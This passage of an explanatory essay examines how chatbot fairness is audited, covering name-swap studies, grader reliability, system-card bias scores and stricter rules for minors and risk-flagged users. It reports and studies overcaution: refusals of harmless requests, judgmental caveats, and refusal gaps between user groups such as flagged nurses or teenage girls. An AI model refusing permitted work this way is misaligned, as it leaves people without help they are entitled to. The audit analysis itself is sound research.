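2. Merge duplicates and turn each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
3. Have the grader answer every question for every pair of replies.
4. Keep the features whose frequencies differ significantly between the groups, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions.

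The grader then judges which of the remaining differences might be harmful.

A subgroup audit fixes the outcome, such as refusal, and searches for a group that receives it unusually often, whereas this algorithm fixes two groups and searches for an outcome that separates them. Both searches can be incomplete, because a regression can miss a violating group and this algorithm tests only the features that the grader proposes in the first step. Searching over groups and features at once would be more thorough, but it would require a test for every pair of group and feature.

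For GPT-4o mini, the algorithm found many small differences. The percentages below show how often the grader chose that gender's reply as having the feature, with ties counted as half. If the name had no effect, they would be about 50%.

| Task | More common for female-sounding names | More common for male-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language (52.1%) | Additional context (51.4%) |
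| Writing a story | More character emotions (52.1%) | Slightly darker tone (51.8%) |
| Recommending restaurants | More emotive expressions (52.5%) | Fewer superlatives (51.6%) |
| Company information | More concise (51.7%) | More formal tone (52.7%) |

The figure on simpler language is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100,000 prompts, its standard error is at most about 0.16 percentage points. The model may occasionally simplify a lot for women. If replies to women were simpler in 4.2% of pairs and there was no difference in the rest, the result would be 52.1%. The figure could also reflect tiny differences in many replies that no reader would notice.

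The main reason for doubt is that the grader often disagreed with people. Its simplicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings, and the two favoured the same reply in just 58% of pairs. The team describes its results as a proof of concept. They are consistent with a slight tendency to simplify for women, but they can't establish that real users would find the replies condescending.

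### The missing refusal rates

Eloundou and colleagues removed refusals before looking for stereotypes and stylistic differences. Sometimes a model refused a request under one name and answered it under another by chance, and the grader often labeled this a harmful bias. If 1% of replies are refusals and only 0.1% of pairs are stereotyped, these chance mismatches can outnumber the stereotyped pairs.

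The team says it checked refusal rates separately for each task, but publishes no figures. This is a large omission, since the data could have reliably shown whether refusal rates differ between groups. If about 1% of replies are refusals, 100,000 replies per group are enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.1 percentage points. The finding of equal quality doesn't show that refusal rates are equal, because a model can write equally good replies to two groups while refusing one of them more often.

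The method also misses some of the differences that matter most to users. The team filtered out the few prompts that stated or implied the user's gender or race, so the study doesn't show how the model responds to someone who writes "as a Black woman". Like any name swap, the method doesn't account for writing style, choice of topic or anything after the first message.

### Race, and race combined with gender

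The grader found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes in most domains. Travel was an exception, largely because the models tended to match restaurants to the user's name. Asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested Asian fusion food to Quynh and an upscale American restaurant to Carole.

The low rates for race are less reliable than those for gender. The correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The team concludes that graders from other companies were not substantially better, which is true of most of its comparisons, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. The difference is uncertain because that test had only 43 pairs, but it is large enough to justify trying a second grader.

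The study includes one result about combined attributes. Gender stereotypes were most common among White-sounding names and least common among Asian-sounding ones. This may mean that the model treats Asian men and women more equally, or that it can't easily infer gender from names such as Jun and Xiao. The grader looked only for stereotypes about women in general, so it could have missed one that applies specifically to Black women.

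Extending this measure to many attributes would be difficult. With twenty yes/no attributes, there are 550 billion pairs of complete profiles, and grading requires knowing what would count as a stereotype for each pair. Refusals are much easier to audit, because a refusal means the same thing for every group.

### From one study to routine tests

OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, and a narrower version appears in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. The user gives a male or female name, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o then grades the differences between the replies. The test uses more than 600 prompts that had often produced biased replies from GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the results by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

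| Model | Published score | Result on the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

These scores show no clear trend. If each of 600 prompts produced one pair of replies, the standard error of GPT-5.5's result would be about 1.3 percentage points, so its 2.4-point disadvantage against GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-5.5's score is within the confidence intervals of its two predecessors.

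GPT-5.5's published score corresponds to a rate of 1.1%, more than ten times the upper limit of 0.1% that the 2024 study found on random prompts. This doesn't show that newer models are more biased, because the prompts may be far more than ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, or a name may have more influence when the user has just mentioned it. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users meet a stereotype. Even comparisons may miss some faults, because prompts that exposed GPT-4o mini's faults may not expose a newer model's.

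OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, keeps the same test. In both cards, the bias section comes just before the assessment of severe risks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, a section on monitoring the model's reasoning appears there instead, and the sections on safety, health, factual errors and alignment contain no first-person fairness test. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results.

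The newer card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". A subgroup audit of refusals and tone would examine these same behaviours, but OpenAI gives only overall results, which could hide worse behaviour for some users.

OpenAI also counts unjustified refusals in a separate test of political bias. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias, according to The Decoder. The test does not vary the user's identity.

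Testing how a model judges other people is a poor substitute for testing how it treats its own users. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic published 18,900 prompts that ask a model to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Eloundou and colleagues mixed these with the same number of ChatGPT prompts, and a standard clustering algorithm separated the two kinds with at least 99.7% accuracy. The prompts are therefore very different, but this does not show that the model's biases differ too. A good result on loan decisions is still weak evidence that a chatbot refuses different groups of users at equal rates.

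A newer technique could extend these audits beyond first messages. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after its release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite only the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The method could detect changes in rare events, such as a rise in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. An auditor with the same access could change the user's name before generating the final reply, and measure refusals in long conversations as well as opening requests. But the earlier replies in each conversation would still be those the model wrote for the real user.

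### Stricter rules for minors and high-risk users

Developers sometimes treat groups of users differently on purpose. In ChatGPT, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. It trained GPT-6 Astra to follow the stricter rules, which OpenAI says apply whenever it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The rules cover subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot and age-restricted goods, and the model won't take part in romantic roleplay with these users. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first set of evaluations dedicated to this age group.

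GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 tests, which measure whether a model stays within the limits for teenagers in difficult cases. A model that refused almost everything a teenager asked would presumably also score well, so the scores don't show whether teenagers get help with harmless questions.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when it flags a user as potentially high-risk. The stricter setting covers more kinds of dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A security researcher and a student could therefore get different answers to the same question because of a flag that neither can see.

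### Separating intended gaps from unintended ones

A plain parity audit would report these policies as violations, since teenagers would have a higher refusal rate than adults. Leaving all minors and flagged users out of the audit would avoid this, but it would also hide any unfair treatment among them. The auditor needs to know which rule applied to each reply and what that rule was meant to restrict. For example, a policy on sexual content or gore doesn't justify refusing to help a 16-year-old with algebra.

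The auditor also has to examine how the company decides who is under 18. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests from users it treats as adults and 12% from users it treats as minors. Its age predictor mistakes 3% of the adults in one group for minors, and 13% of the adults in another. The refusal rates for adults in the two groups are then

0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 12% = 2.3% and 0.87 × 2% + 0.13 × 12% = 3.3%.

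The gap disappears if the auditor compares only users with the same predicted age, because both groups then have the same rate, either 2% or 12%. To find the gap, the auditor must know the real ages of at least a sample of users.

Age prediction fits the original theory well because an age predictor is a classifier with a true outcome. An auditor can therefore search for subgroups of adults with high false positive rates, as Kearns and colleagues propose. A developer could also multicalibrate the predicted probabilities, but this would not equalise the false positive rates if one group contained more teenagers than another.

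Risk flags are harder to audit because, for most flagged users, nobody knows whether they would have caused harm. An auditor can still check how often each subgroup gets flagged and how many of the flagged users' refused requests were harmless. If nurses who ask about overdoses are flagged unusually often, their requests alone may show that the flags are wrong.

A stricter rule can also affect some minors more than others. To test for this, the auditor can send the same harmless questions while varying the age setting and the name independently. Suppose the questions are about diet and exercise, and the refusal rates are as follows:

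| Name | Treated as an adult | Treated as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Female-sounding | 4% | 30% |
| Male-sounding | 4% | 18% |

The age policy could justify some increase in refusals for both sexes, but not the 12-point gap between girls and boys, unless the company can give a separate reason. An audit would miss this gap if it covered only adults or attributed every extra refusal for minors to the policy.

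To run this test, auditors must be able to control the age setting. Eloundou and colleagues published the messages that pass custom instructions to OpenAI's models, so outsiders can already vary names and profiles. Auditors would need a similar way to set the predicted age and the risk flag. Without it, an auditor who sent thousands of borderline questions from a few test accounts might lead the company to flag them, and would then be measuring how the chatbot treats suspected attackers.
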